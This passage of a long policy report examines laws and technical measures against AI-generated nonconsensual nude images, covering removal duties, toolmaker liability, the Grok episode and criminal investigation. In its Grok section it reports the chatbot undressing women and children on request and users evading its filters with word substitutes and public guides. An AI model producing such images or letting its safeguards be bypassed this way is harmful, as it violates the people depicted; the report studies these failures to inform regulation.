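A difference that large is not due to chance. The researchers attributed it to the legal consequences of ignoring each type of report. A platform that ignores a valid copyright notice may have to pay damages, whereas X faced no similar risk for ignoring a nudity report. They concluded that victims needed a dedicated law. The test covered one platform and a few accounts with small audiences, so it cannot show how other companies handled similar reports or how X would have handled a picture that was spreading quickly.

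The study covers the period before the removal duty, although the conference that published it took place in October 2026, according to UMSI's *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online*. Repeating the study would be the best test of the TAKE IT DOWN Act, but it would be difficult to do honestly. An invented woman cannot sign a removal request, and a real volunteer would have agreed to the posting, so she could not truthfully call it nonconsensual.

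The only test published since the deadline approached seems to be more limited. Journalists reviewed the reporting forms of 16 apps and platforms three times between 12 and 19 May for Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes*. Such a review can show whether people have somewhere to send a request, but not how many pictures a platform removes within 48 hours.

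#### Why copyright rarely helps

Copyright in a photo normally belongs to the person who took it. If the coworker's holiday photo was a selfie, she can argue that the fake is an unauthorised adaptation of her work and send a DMCA notice. If her sister took it, her sister has to send the notice or transfer the copyright to her. If a stranger on the beach took it, the coworker might never find out who owns the copyright.

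A face swap is even harder to get removed, because the body may come from a film that belongs to a pornography studio. The studio could ask for the fake's removal, but it has no particular reason to help the woman whose face was used.

A copyright notice has drawbacks even when the picture is a selfie. The notice must include her name and address, and the platform may pass it on to the man who posted the picture. If he sends a counter-notice, the platform will usually restore the picture within about two weeks unless she sues him. *A Law of One's Own* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) traces such problems to the law's purpose, which was to protect copyright holders. Section 3 applies regardless of who took the picture.

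### What reporting is like

For *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury*, Li, Kennon and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 people in the United States who had tried to get intimate images of themselves removed. The interviews took place between April and August 2025, before platforms had a federal duty to respond. Of the ten people who said how long it took before they could stop reporting, three needed 12 hours or less and seven needed between several months and three years. Two more were still reporting. Some of those who had stopped reporting had also stopped looking for new copies, so some images may have remained online.

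One person's nude photos were stolen in a breach of their Snapchat account and posted on sites alongside identifying details. They no longer had the photos, so they had to find them online and take screenshots to send to Google. They deleted the screenshots afterwards, then had to repeat the process five more times because reports failed or someone reuploaded the photos. They also worried that hackers might steal the screenshots from Google.

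Steps that people took to protect themselves sometimes made reporting impossible. A woman who deleted abusive messages on Discord lost the evidence she needed for a report. On Reddit, she blocked and unblocked the man who was threatening her, and then could not report him. Another person faced impersonation, harassment and stolen erotic photos all at once, but Instagram's form allowed only one category, so they searched online for the one most likely to get a response.

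The interviews covered only 13 people, some of them recruited through organisations for victims, so they cannot be used to estimate how often these problems occur. They do show which problems the Act could fix. A single form with four required items should make the choice of category less important, and a deadline gives people a date after which they can complain. Under the Act, a woman still has to find the picture and look at it again.

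### Platforms' own rules

A platform's rules can cover pictures that the law does not. Reddit bans faked sexual images of real people. It also bans pictures of someone's intimate parts under clothing if a user posts them in a sexualised way without permission, which could cover version 4. X's policy on nonconsensual nudity includes pictures that put someone's face on another person's nude body, but the 2024 audit shows that a written policy may have little effect.

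In 2024, Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions, ruled on two cases that show how fame can affect enforcement of the same rule. The cases involved AI-generated nudes of two female public figures, one Indian and one American. Meta had already added the American woman's picture to its bank of image fingerprints, so its systems automatically removed a new copy. A user reported the Indian woman's picture on Instagram, but Meta closed the report after 48 hours without a review. It removed the picture only after the Board took up the case.

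Meta told the Board that it had relied on news reports to decide which picture to add to the bank. The Board objected that many victims are not public figures and so will never be in the news. The coworker is one such victim. Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, her own request has to be enough to get the image removed.

### Britain and the European Union

The UK's *Online Safety Act 2023* imposes a broader duty on platforms to take proportionate steps to stop people encountering certain kinds of illegal content, including intimate images shared without consent. Platforms must also remove such content swiftly once they know about it. The regulator, Ofcom, checks whether a company's systems are adequate but does not rule on individual complaints. In 2025 it proposed that some services should use hash matching for intimate images. In February 2026 the government also announced plans for a 48-hour limit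 for removing them.

In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires hosting services to let anyone report illegal content, and to decide on reports in a timely and careful way. What counts as illegal depends partly on each country's criminal law. The largest platforms must also assess and reduce the risks their services create. The Commission's investigation of X over Grok is based on this requirement.

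| | TAKE IT DOWN Act | UK Online Safety Act | EU Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to remove | 48 hours | "Swiftly", with no number in the 2023 Act | "Timely", with no number |
| Search engines | Probably not covered | Covered | The largest must reduce risks |
| Version 4 (see-through swimsuit) | Probably not covered | Probably covered | Depends on national law |
| Duty to prevent uploads | None stated | Proportionate measures | Risk reduction by the largest platforms, but no general duty to monitor |
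| The poster's right to object | None stated | Complaint to the platform | Complaint, then an independent dispute body |
| Maximum penalty | $53,088 per violation | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is more | 6% of worldwide annual turnover |

The 48-hour rule is probably the most useful for a single picture on a cooperative American site, because the woman knows exactly when the platform is late. The European laws put more pressure on a large company that fails thousands of people, because the penalty depends on its revenue. The EU law also lets users seek compensation from a platform for losses that its violations cause.

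European data protection law may require even more. In December 2025 the EU's highest court ruled on a case in which someone had used a Romanian woman's photos and phone number in an advertisement falsely claiming that she offered sexual services. The marketplace site removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it. The court held that the operator should have identified advertisements containing sensitive personal data before publication and checked whether the advertiser was the person in them. It is unclear how far that reasoning extends to social networks, where users post far more and expect their posts to appear at once.

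### False notices and over-removal

The Electronic Frontier Foundation and more than 20 other groups say the wording of the TAKE IT DOWN Act creates serious problems for everyone, according to All About Cookies' *Take It Down Act Goes Into Full Effect May 19*. One worry is that people will use removal requests against lawful material. A man could impersonate an adult performer and ask a site to delete the videos she sells, or a politician could describe an embarrassing news photo as a nonconsensual intimate image. President Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he would use the law for himself because, he said, nobody got treated worse online.

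The DMCA has some safeguards against wrongful takedowns. People who send notices must declare under penalty of perjury that they are authorised to act for the copyright owner, and they can be liable for knowing misrepresentations. The person who posted the material can object. Section 3 has none of these safeguards. It also has no exception for matters of public concern, although the criminal offence does.

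Platforms also have a financial reason to remove pictures they are unsure about. The Act protects them from liability if they remove material in good faith because unlawful publication appears evident, even if they turn out to be wrong. Suppose a moderator thinks there is a 2% chance that a doubtful request is valid and that the FTC would penalise the platform for refusing it. The expected penalty is about $1,060, while one user's post earns the platform almost nothing.

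The test on X supports both this worry and the case for a removal law. X accepted all 25 of the researchers' copyright claims, which may have been weak because American law generally gives no copyright in a picture that software generated without enough human authorship.

Supporters can reply that the duty covers a much narrower class of pictures than copyright law does, and that most people lose little if a platform wrongly removes a nude for a few days. That answers the coworker's case well, but it is a poor answer for performers who earn a living from such pictures. Supporters can also point out that the Act punishes only a failure to "reasonably comply", which leaves a platform room to reject an obviously false request, and that it doesn't stop a platform from restoring a picture removed by mistake.

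Congress could address much of the objection without slowing removal by penalising people who knowingly send false requests and letting posters appeal after the picture is offline. A poster could use an appeal to prolong the dispute with the person depicted, but the picture would stay down in the meantime.

### Encryption and compulsory searches

Congress exempted email from the removal duty but not encrypted messaging. Critics fear that providers will respond by weakening encryption or scanning pictures on users' phones before they are sent. Either would expose the private conversations of people who have done nothing wrong, including victims who rely on encrypted chats to talk to a lawyer or a shelter.

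Providers have a fair defence under the wording. A company that cannot read messages does not know of any copies in them, and efforts that would require it to rebuild its service are probably not "reasonable". The FTC has not publicly demanded that anyone break encryption, but providers are relying on its restraint, and an express exclusion would be safer. People like the coworker would lose little from an exclusion, since the removal duty hardly helps them in encrypted chats.

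Compulsory scanning could also damage criminal cases. Government searches usually require a warrant. If the government makes a company search its users' files, a court may treat the search as the government's own and exclude evidence found without one. Techdirt's *The Trump FTC’s War On Porn* (2025) warns that a settlement between the FTC and a large content platform over child abuse images will let accused offenders go free. That risk is smaller under section 3, because the platform looks for copies of a picture someone has reported. It would grow if Congress required platforms to check every upload against a list.

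## Duties on the makers and sellers of image tools

A removal request helps only after someone has posted an image and the person in it has found it. In version 1 of the coworker example, the man keeps the nude picture to himself, so no platform has anything to remove. But the company whose software made the picture could have refused to make it, which is the main reason lawmakers have started to regulate toolmakers as well as users. Another reason is that police have to investigate users one at a time, while a single nudify tool can serve hundreds of thousands of them.

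A badly drafted duty on makers and sellers can affect many people who have done nothing wrong, because software that can undress someone in a photo may also retouch wedding portraits or show shoppers how a dress would look on them. Such duties also do little about software that people have already downloaded.

### The supply chain

Ding and colleagues sort the technologies behind these images into 11 categories.

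| Part of the chain | What it contributes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training datasets | Pictures that models learn from | Researchers found pornography and nonconsensual images in widely used datasets |
| Image models | The ability to generate a body | Stable Diffusion, Flux, xAI's Aurora |
| Nudify tools and chatbots | An easy way to use a model | DeepNude, Grok |
| Distribution platforms | An audience | X, MrDeepFakes |
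| Deepfake forums | Technical help | A Telegram group that shared ways around Grok's limits |
| Search engines | A way to find tools and images | Searches for nudify apps on Google, Yahoo and Bing led to one within 20 results |
| Advertising platforms | New customers | Thousands of nudify advertisements on Instagram |
| App stores | Downloads and billing | Nudify apps in Apple's and Google's stores |
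| Developer platforms | Storage for models and code | GitHub, Hugging Face, Civitai |
| Hosting and sign-in services | Infrastructure | Amazon and Cloudflare served 62 of 85 nudify sites, and 53 offered Google sign-in |
| Payment firms | Revenue | Card companies, cryptocurrency |

Nudify sites depend heavily on companies that have reputations to protect. An anonymous operator abroad may ignore an American court but would struggle to run a business without hosting or card payments. In 2025, 47 state attorneys general sent nonbinding letters urging search engines to steer users away from nudify tools and payment firms to drop the tools' sellers.

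Operators of nudify sites advertise that they use AI but do not say which model. Ding and colleagues found no study that links particular sites to particular models, so a victim might not know which model developer to sue.

#### The business

Gibson and colleagues (2025) studied 20 popular nudify sites. According to the summary by Fontana and colleagues, many targeted women specifically, and some offered to show the person in sexual positions as well as undressed. This marketing matters legally because an operator who advertises a tool for undressing women can hardly claim to have built it for something else.

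The Tech Transparency Project reported in January 2026 that the nudify apps it found in app stores had $117 million in revenue. That is about 17 cents for each of their 705 million downloads, so most users probably paid nothing. Apple and Google took a share of this revenue, which gave them a financial reason to leave the apps in their stores.

Downloadable models are different because many of the people who share them charge nothing. Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2025) found almost 35,000 deepfake model variants, which people had downloaded nearly 15 million times since late 2022. About 96% of the variants depicted women, including Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Someone with a powerful graphics card could train a variant in 15 minutes from as few as 20 pictures, and many people have posted at least 20 photos of themselves. The download figure does not show how many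 people used the models, because one person can download dozens.

### What makes a toolmaker liable

A law on toolmakers can make liability depend on any of the following:

- purpose: the company designed or marketed the tool to make these images
- knowledge: the company knew, or ignored clear signs, that people were using it to make them
- safeguards: the company did too little to prevent foreseeable misuse

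The table shows which of these the main laws and lawsuits rely on.

| Measure | Target | Liability depends on | Latest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Suppliers of AI systems | Purpose, or inadequate safeguards | In force since 2 December 2026 |
| UK plan | Makers and suppliers of nudification tools | Purpose | Government announcement, December 2025 |
| California, AB 621 | Deepfake services and firms that support them | Mainly knowledge | In force since January 2026 |
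| Minnesota | Anyone who controls a website, app or other service | Allowing users to nudify pictures | Enforcement blocked since October 2026 |
| Tennessee | People who have, make or distribute tools | Purpose and knowledge | Enacted in 2025 |
| Arkansas | Developers and providers of image generators | Inadequate safeguards | Enacted in 2025 |
| San Francisco's lawsuit | Operators of 16 nudify sites | Business practices that break other laws | One settlement in June 2025 |
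| Meta's lawsuit | A company advertising a nudify app | Breaking Meta's advertising rules | Filed in June 2025 |

#### The European Union

The EU's ban is part of a set of amendments to the AI Act. The European Commission's proposal of November 2025 did not include it. The Council, which represents national governments, added it in March 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The European Parliament approved the amendments by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *AI Act* press release. The same vote postponed several unrelated AI rules, so the abstentions are a poor measure of support for the ban.

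Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the new text. It covers AI systems that make realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person engaged in sexually explicit activities, without the person's explicit consent. Nobody may put such a system on the EU market in either of these situations:

- making those images is the system's intended purpose
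- the images are a foreseeable and reproducible result that users can get without "significant technical modification", and the system lacks adequate safeguards

The official reasons for the law, called recitals and reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, list possible safeguards. A developer could remove nude pictures from the training data, train the model to refuse requests for prohibited images, or check each result before showing it to the user. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. A tool built specifically to make intimate images of real people needs a reliable way to collect and demonstrate their consent. Courts use the recitals as guidance, but the recitals are not binding on their own.

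The ban probably covers a tool that makes the picture in version 4, where she wears a see-through swimsuit, if her nipples are visible. The recitals exclude partly nude pictures only where the intimate parts "are not revealed", and transparent fabric reveals them. The ban does not cover a tool that only puts women in ordinary bikinis, even if every user uses it to humiliate someone.

The AI Act also forbids "deployers" from using a system to make these images, but its definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional activities. The ban will therefore rarely affect the man in the coworker example. Whether he has committed an offence depends on national criminal law.

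#### Britain

In December 2025 the UK government announced that it would make creating or supplying nudification tools a crime. Ministers later said they would use the bill that became the Crime and Policing Act 2026. They described an offence that would apply to tools built for nudification, which would leave out a general chatbot such as Grok. The Act takes a similar approach to child sexual abuse images, targeting AI tools made or adapted to generate them.

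#### American states

Tennessee's law covers tools "designed for the purpose of" creating prohibited material. Arkansas lets its attorney general sue a tool's provider if someone has used the tool to create a deepfake and the provider had no reasonable safeguards. Ding and colleagues point out that a nudify app nobody has used yet could therefore violate Tennessee's law but not Arkansas's.

Minnesota's ban applies even without bad purpose, knowledge or carelessness. Ding and colleagues read it as covering apps and websites but not the models they use.

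California's AB 621 focuses on companies that keep nudify services running. A person depicted in a sexual deepfake can sue those who knowingly facilitate or recklessly assist its creation or disclosure. If a host or payment firm receives evidence that a customer runs a deepfake pornography service and still supports it 30 days later, the law presumes that the firm has broken it. The state's attorney general and local government lawyers can also seek penalties. The notice period is useful because it sets a clear point after which a firm can no longer claim ignorance, without requiring it to inspect all its customers in advance.

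#### Lawsuits under older laws

In August 2024, without a law specific to nudify tools, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 nudify sites that had received more than 200 million visits in six months. One was advertised as an alternative to taking a woman on dates. Chiu used California's unfair competition law, which lets public lawyers sue businesses whose practices break other laws, in this case those against deepfake pornography, leaked intimate images and child sexual abuse material. In June 2025 one operator, Briver LLC, agreed to pay $100,000 and stop running such sites.

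Meta's lawsuit against Joy Timeline HK, the company behind the CrushAI app, has a narrower aim. Meta sued in Hong Kong in June 2025 to stop the company from advertising on Facebook and Instagram, saying it had repeatedly evaded Meta's ad review. A victory would keep one advertiser off Meta's services but give nothing to the women in the pictures, and the app could still advertise elsewhere.

### Three tools under four rules

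The next table shows how these standards apply to a nudify app, a general chatbot and an open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download).

| Rule | Nudify app | General chatbot | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Liable | Usually not liable | Usually not liable, unless someone adapted it for this |
| Knowledge | Liable | Depends on complaints and internal records | Difficult, because the developer cannot see what users make |
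| Inadequate safeguards | Liable unless it verifies consent | Depends on how easily users can get the images | Depends on what the developer did before release |
| No nudification allowed (Minnesota) | Liable | Liable even with good safeguards | Probably not liable for the files alone |

A purpose test works well against a site called something like "Undress Her". But its operator could rename it a clothes editor and remove the crude advertisements without changing how the software works. Courts would then have to infer the purpose from prices, default settings and what most customers did. A purpose test also leaves out chatbots almost entirely, though one of them, Grok, has produced sexual deepfakes in large numbers.

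If liability depends on knowledge, a company has a reason not to look for abuse. It may know from the news that users are undressing people but not know about any particular picture. AB 621's notice rule reduces this problem for support companies, but only after someone identifies the service and sends the evidence.

Minnesota's rule avoids arguments about a company's state of mind, but it treats a careful company like a reckless one. If users asked a chatbot for a million nude pictures of real people and it refused 99% of the requests, it would still make 10,000 pictures. If each picture counted as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be $5 billion, at $500,000 per violation. A company facing that risk might disable all photo editing of people or leave the state.

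A safeguards test is the most sensible test for chatbots, because the company can control each request and regulators can compare its defences with those of competitors. However, an engineer cannot tell from the words "reasonable" or "state of the art" whether a 1% failure rate is acceptable, and the answer may change as filters improve. The Commission's draft guidelines, open for comment until 8 January 2027, may help.

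Open-weight models are the hardest case for every rule. A developer can remove nude pictures from the training data, but users can restore the model's ability to generate nudes with further training. Under the EU text, the developer's liability may depend on whether such training is a "significant technical modification". It is unclear whether fifteen minutes of automated training would qualify, though it does change the model itself. The case is clearer against someone who trains and publishes a variant intended for nudes of a particular woman. Because the law applies to AI systems, the developer could also argue that a file of model weights is only a component of one.

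### The first days of the EU ban

*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis and Shultz, 2026) reports that, despite the ban, most of the biggest nudify sites were still accessible in at least two EU countries on 2 December. Nine of the ten most popular were accessible, according to *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). Mantzarlis and Shultz uploaded a realistic AI-generated picture of a woman to each of the ten sites. Eight removed some of her clothing, and six undressed her completely without payment. The only protection was a box that users ticked to confirm they had consent.

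The test is good evidence that the sites lacked safeguards, even though the woman did not exist and the pictures therefore showed no identifiable person. A site that accepts a ticked box as proof of consent would treat a real woman's photo the same way. The coworker would have no chance to object, because the man would tick the box for her.

National authorities and the European Commission's AI Office share enforcement of the EU ban on nudification apps. Austria's Green party complained that the country had not yet named a responsible authority (Grüne, 2026). The maximum fine is €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. That could deter a large chatbot company, but an anonymous operator may never pay.

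The Commission also used the Digital Services Act to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they had done to stop people from finding nudify apps. Questioning these companies, which are easy to find, may achieve more than pursuing each app's operator. An individual can also complain to an authority or go to court, but a woman whose colleague made a picture of her privately would need to know which tool he used.

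### The Grok episode

In late December 2025, xAI made it easy to edit pictures with Grok on X, including photos that other people had posted. Users soon asked it to undress women or put them in bikinis, and some of the people in the photos were children.

Several groups tried to estimate the volume. The hourly rates in the second and third rows are simple averages.

| Source of the estimate | Period | Sexualised images | Per hour |
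|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's analysis published by Bloomberg | 24 hours in early January | About 161,000 | 6,700 |
| *The New York Times* | Nine days | 1.8 million | 8,300 |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 11 days | 3 million | 11,400 |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different dates and use different definitions of a sexualised image. By every estimate, Grok was producing thousands of these images an hour. None of the estimates is a count of illegal images, because many of the images showed people in swimwear or underwear, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, did not check whether the people had consented.

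The Center also estimated that about 23,000 of the 3 million images showed children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, calls these child sexual abuse material. That is probably too definite, because the figure is extrapolated from a sample and a sexualised picture of a child does not always meet the legal definition. Even if only a small fraction of the 23,000 met it, that would be a serious failure.

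#### What X changed

On 9 January, X began letting only paying subscribers ask the Grok chatbot for images. According to Ding and colleagues, journalists found that non-subscribers could still use the same model through Grok's website, its phone app and other parts of X. Lefkowitz (2026), who analysed 43 incidents, argued that charging for the feature made money from it without dealing with the risk. Users also got past the filters by using substitutes for obvious words.

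Fontana and colleagues found that the wider restrictions X announced on 14 January did not stop the edits either. In April, NBC News reported that Apple had threatened to remove Grok from its App Store. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that a WIRED investigation in June found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok.com. Guides to evading the restrictions were publicly available.

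X appears to have put little effort into Grok's safeguards, so their failure doesn't show that safeguards cannot work. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, although Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year. X also published three annual risk reports for EU regulators, none of which assessed Grok. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. A company that tried harder would probably have stopped many more of the images, though we can't tell from Grok's record how many.

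#### Investigations and lawsuits

*Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, an update from the law firm Paul, Weiss, reports that the Commission, Ofcom, and the British and Irish data protection authorities all opened formal investigations connected with AI-generated sexual images. Under data protection law, a recognisable photo is personal data, so a company needs a lawful basis for processing it. That rule could help an ordinary person even if the altered picture doesn't meet a criminal definition of "intimate".

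On 3 December 2026, Vergnolle described the Commission's investigation as undecided and still a test to come. Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) reports that, in a separate case, the EU fined X €120 million in late 2025 and accepted X's proposed remedies the following July. The new ban does not cover pictures that Grok made in January. If Grok makes more on X now, the Commission can apply the ban directly, because it enforces the AI Act for systems built into the largest platforms.

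Ofcom began investigating X in January. X said at the time that users who asked Grok for illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026).

California's attorney general opened an investigation in January and sent xAI a letter demanding that it stop. Virginia and Oregon did not sue until November, and the women's proposed class action in California has dealt with preliminary questions such as where to hear the case. SpaceX, which owns xAI, estimated its legal risks related to Grok at the equivalent of more than €460 million in a filing before its stock market listing, according to Clubic.

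xAI has meanwhile gone to court against a user. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, reports that the company accuses a man from South Carolina of making sexual abuse images of children with the chatbot. xAI can fairly say that he chose to make them. But his responsibility doesn't remove the company's, since the law can hold a person liable for misusing a product and its maker liable for designing it carelessly.

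### Does Section 230 protect a company whose own model makes the image?

Section 230 shields a company only from claims over material that someone else provided. xAI could argue that the user provides the image Grok generates, because the user chooses the photo and types the request. The statute also protects suppliers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", and courts have often protected providers of neutral tools that people use unlawfully.

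The woman in the picture has a better argument. The user supplied only a clothed photo of her and a short sentence, so the naked body must have come from the company's model. In 2008 the Ninth Circuit held that a flatmate-matching site, which had required users to answer questions about their sex and sexual orientation, could lose its legal protection for content if it contributed materially to what made the content unlawful. A nudified photo is unlawful because of the nudity, which the model generates.

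In 2023, during arguments in another case, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 does not protect content an AI system generates. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the law, have taken a similar view. These statements and the trial judge's ruling on Meta's advertising tool in *Bouck* all support the woman, though none of them binds a court. A company that generates the nude image itself will probably lose the protection.

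She could also base her claim on the product's design. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit allowed parents to sue Snapchat over a filter that displayed a user's speed, which they said had encouraged a fatal car crash. Section 230 did not apply, because the claim concerned a dangerous design and did not treat Snapchat as the publisher of anyone's message. The coworker could argue that a company was careless to release a photo editor that undresses people on request. This might work even in version 1, where nobody has published the picture.

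Even if a company lost Section 230's protection, the person depicted would still need to show that it broke some other law, and many of those laws require knowledge. A company whose chatbot posts pictures automatically may not know about any particular one.

App stores, hosts and advertising platforms have a stronger defence because someone else made the nudify app or its advertisement. They may use Section 230 to challenge claims under laws such as AB 621. A company that contributed less to the picture will be harder to sue, even if cutting off its services would be the quickest way to stop the tool.

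### Protecting a photo before posting it

People can also try to protect their own photos with software that adds invisible noise. Of the four methods that Qiwei and colleagues tested in BODYBENCH, only AdvPaint worked well, and only when it had protected exactly the area the attacker redrew.

Their score runs from 0 to 1, and a higher score means the result shows less nudity and bare skin. Unprotected photos scored 0.489 when the attacker redrew only the body, because the editing software did not always produce a nude. The table shows the results when the protected area exactly matched the area the attacker redrew.

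| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| No protection | 0.489 |
| PhotoGuard | 0.328 |
| DiffusionGuard | 0.420 |
| DiffVax | 0.641 |
| AdvPaint | 0.951 |

PhotoGuard and DiffusionGuard did worse than no protection, and DiffVax left obvious noise on the photo. In a picture 512 pixels wide, AdvPaint's score fell to 0.739 when the attacker enlarged the area being edited by 7 pixels, and to 0.457 at 15 pixels. Common editing software enlarges and blurs this area to make the edges look natural, so a user could defeat the protection without knowing it was there.

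Three of the methods made it much harder for face recognition software to match the edited picture to the original, but this would not help the coworker much if her colleagues could still recognise her.

All the tests used Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older model, so they do not show how the methods would perform against Grok or a current nudify site. Earlier evaluations overstated how well such methods worked, partly because they measured how much the pixels changed rather than whether the person ended up naked. Even a much better method would have to be applied before a photo went online, so the coworker could not protect the holiday pictures she had already posted or the ones her friends took of her.

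## Identifying and prosecuting the person responsible

Once a picture exists, the woman in the coworker example needs police to show who made or shared it. That takes at least six steps. She has to find out about the picture and report it. Police have to recognise a crime, trace whoever committed it and get evidence from a device or a company. A prosecutor then has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. If each step succeeded four times in five, only about 26% of pictures would lead to a charge. The success rate is invented to illustrate how most cases can fail even when each step usually succeeds.

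### Finding out and reporting

When the victim is a child, police often hear about the images from a company. In January 2025, an Ohio task force received several reports about a man's activity on the messaging app Kik, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Ohio in *Hilliard man sentenced to 14 years in prison*. He had used AI to turn pictures of children he knew into child pornography. Reports also helped start the criminal investigation of a Grok user whom xAI later sued, according to IBTimes UK's *xAI Sues Grok User Already Charged with CSAM* (2026).

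No company has to report a fake of an adult, so police usually learn of one only if the woman tells them. If the man keeps the picture to himself, as in version 1 of the coworker example, she will probably never know.

A woman who knows who is responsible may still not go to the police, especially if she mainly wants the picture gone. To make a complaint, she has to show the picture to strangers, perhaps hand over her phone, and accuse someone she sees every day at work. English law at least forbids the media from naming her.

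Tech Times UK's *I Felt Violated and Unsafe* (2026) covers a report by the charity Refuge and the End Violence Against Women Coalition in which survivors who went to the police describe inadequate responses. Officers closed the case of one woman whose intimate photos had leaked. Individual accounts cannot show how often this happens, but they may discourage other women from coming forward.

### Deciding whether it is a crime

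Some officers underestimate how realistic deepfakes can look. Matthew Faranda-Diedrich, a lawyer who works with police on deepfake cases, says in Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* that people often think of Photoshop and expect an obvious fake. He had never heard of such a case two years earlier, and now he has five or six at a time. Refuge wants specialist training for police and prosecutors.

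That training would have to cover law as well as technology, because whether police can treat an image as a crime, and under which law, can depend on when and where it was made. An English officer who receives a complaint about a picture made in January 2026 needs to know that the creation offence started on 6 February. Ohio has no law specifically about deepfakes, according to *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026). An officer there would have to consider harassment or stalking laws, or pass the case to the FBI. If the suspect and the victim live in different places, each police force may also expect the other to investigate.

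A case can fail if prosecutors run out of time to bring charges. Federal prosecutors generally have five years to bring a charge under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, but Texas allows only two for its deepfake offence. England's extended limit of three years for making an image can also be too short. If a man made a picture of a woman on 1 March 2026 and she discovered and reported it in January 2029, police would have about two months to examine his devices and get the case to court. The ordinary six-month limit, which still applied to the basic sharing offence in July 2026, would have expired by September 2026.

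### Tracing an anonymous account

In version 3, the man posts the picture on a public forum, possibly from a new account with a made-up name. The forum probably has an email address for him and the IP address he used, a number that identifies an internet connection. The email company may have his phone number, and his internet provider can identify the customer who had that IP address at that minute. Police have to approach each company separately, and in the United States they have several ways to do it.

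| Legal tool | What it does | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Preservation request from police | Makes a company keep the records it already has for 90 days, which police can renew for another 90 | Does not let police see the records |
| Subpoena | Demands basic details such as a name, payment information and connection times | Does not normally reach recent private messages |
| Search warrant | Can obtain messages, pictures and chatbot prompts | A judge must find probable cause, meaning a fair chance that the search will turn up evidence of a crime |
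| Subpoena in a civil case | Lets the woman seek basic details herself | She must sue first, and the company cannot give her the contents of messages |

The preservation request is urgent because American law sets no general minimum time for keeping such records. If the internet provider deletes its connection logs after six months and the woman finds the post after eight, investigators can no longer trace the IP address to a subscriber. She cannot send a binding preservation request herself, though her lawyer can ask the company to keep the records.

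Removing the picture quickly can make the man responsible harder to trace, because the username and time of posting may disappear when the forum deletes the post. A woman who wants both removal and a prosecution therefore needs to save the page, including its address, before she requests removal.

A victim can sue an unknown poster as "John Doe" and ask the judge to let her subpoena the forum for his identifying details. The First Amendment protects anonymous speech, so judges usually want some evidence that her claim is sound before they unmask him. The picture provides much of that evidence, so she should have an easier time than a restaurant that wants to unmask the author of a bad review.

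Even a successful trace leads only to an internet connection, which several people may share at home and hundreds may share at an office. The person responsible may also have used a VPN, a service that replaces the customer's IP address with its own. If the VPN company keeps no logs, police need another lead, such as an email account or a payment.

### When the company is abroad

Police cannot normally use their own country's court orders to force a foreign company to hand over records, so they ask for mutual legal assistance. Their government sends the request to the foreign government, which takes it to a court that can order the company to comply. This often takes many months. Under an international treaty on cybercrime, police can ask for the records to be preserved in the meantime.

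Since October 2022, a faster arrangement between Britain and the United States has let investigators in one country send orders directly to companies in the other. But it covers only crimes with a maximum sentence of at least three years. The English offences of making, requesting, sharing and threatening to share an intimate image carry two years at most, so none of them qualifies on its own, though blackmail and serious stalking would. In a case like the coworker's, British police would therefore have to use the slow route or hope that an American company helped voluntarily. US law lets the company give foreign police an account holder's basic details, but doesn't require it to.

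#### British police and Grok

*Grok Deepfake Victims Left Without Justice* (Felicity, 2026) reports that several British investigations into images made with Grok had failed to identify or prosecute anyone by September 2026. The broadcaster Jess Davies was among the women affected. Investigators faced similar problems across the cases: anonymous accounts, difficulty getting information from X, and suspects overseas. The three-year threshold may be part of the explanation, but X could still have volunteered the account details.

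For pictures made in January, police had to rely on the offence of sharing, because neither making nor requesting them was yet an offence. A suspect could argue that Grok's account, not his, had posted the picture. Prosecutors could reply that he had made it available by asking for it in a public thread.

These cases are hard even to count. Greater Manchester Police's *Freedom of Information Request Reference No* (2026) describes a search of the force's sexual offence records from 1 December 2025 to 13 January 2026 for the keyword "AI". The search found nothing relating to Grok or X, but this does not show that nobody in Manchester complained. It could have missed a complaint if an officer had written "deepfake" instead of "AI" or recorded it as harassment.

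International cooperation can work when the target is large enough. American, Italian and French authorities acted together against sites that published fake nudes of famous women, according to the Council of Europe's *Domain names publishing nude digital forgeries of famous women seized*. Few governments would make the same effort over a single fake image of an ordinary adult.

### When the woman already suspects someone

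If the coworker had sent her holiday photo to only five people, and one of them had been making remarks about her body, police would know whose records to request and could skip most of the tracing. That would be a large advantage, especially if he and the company were in the same country.

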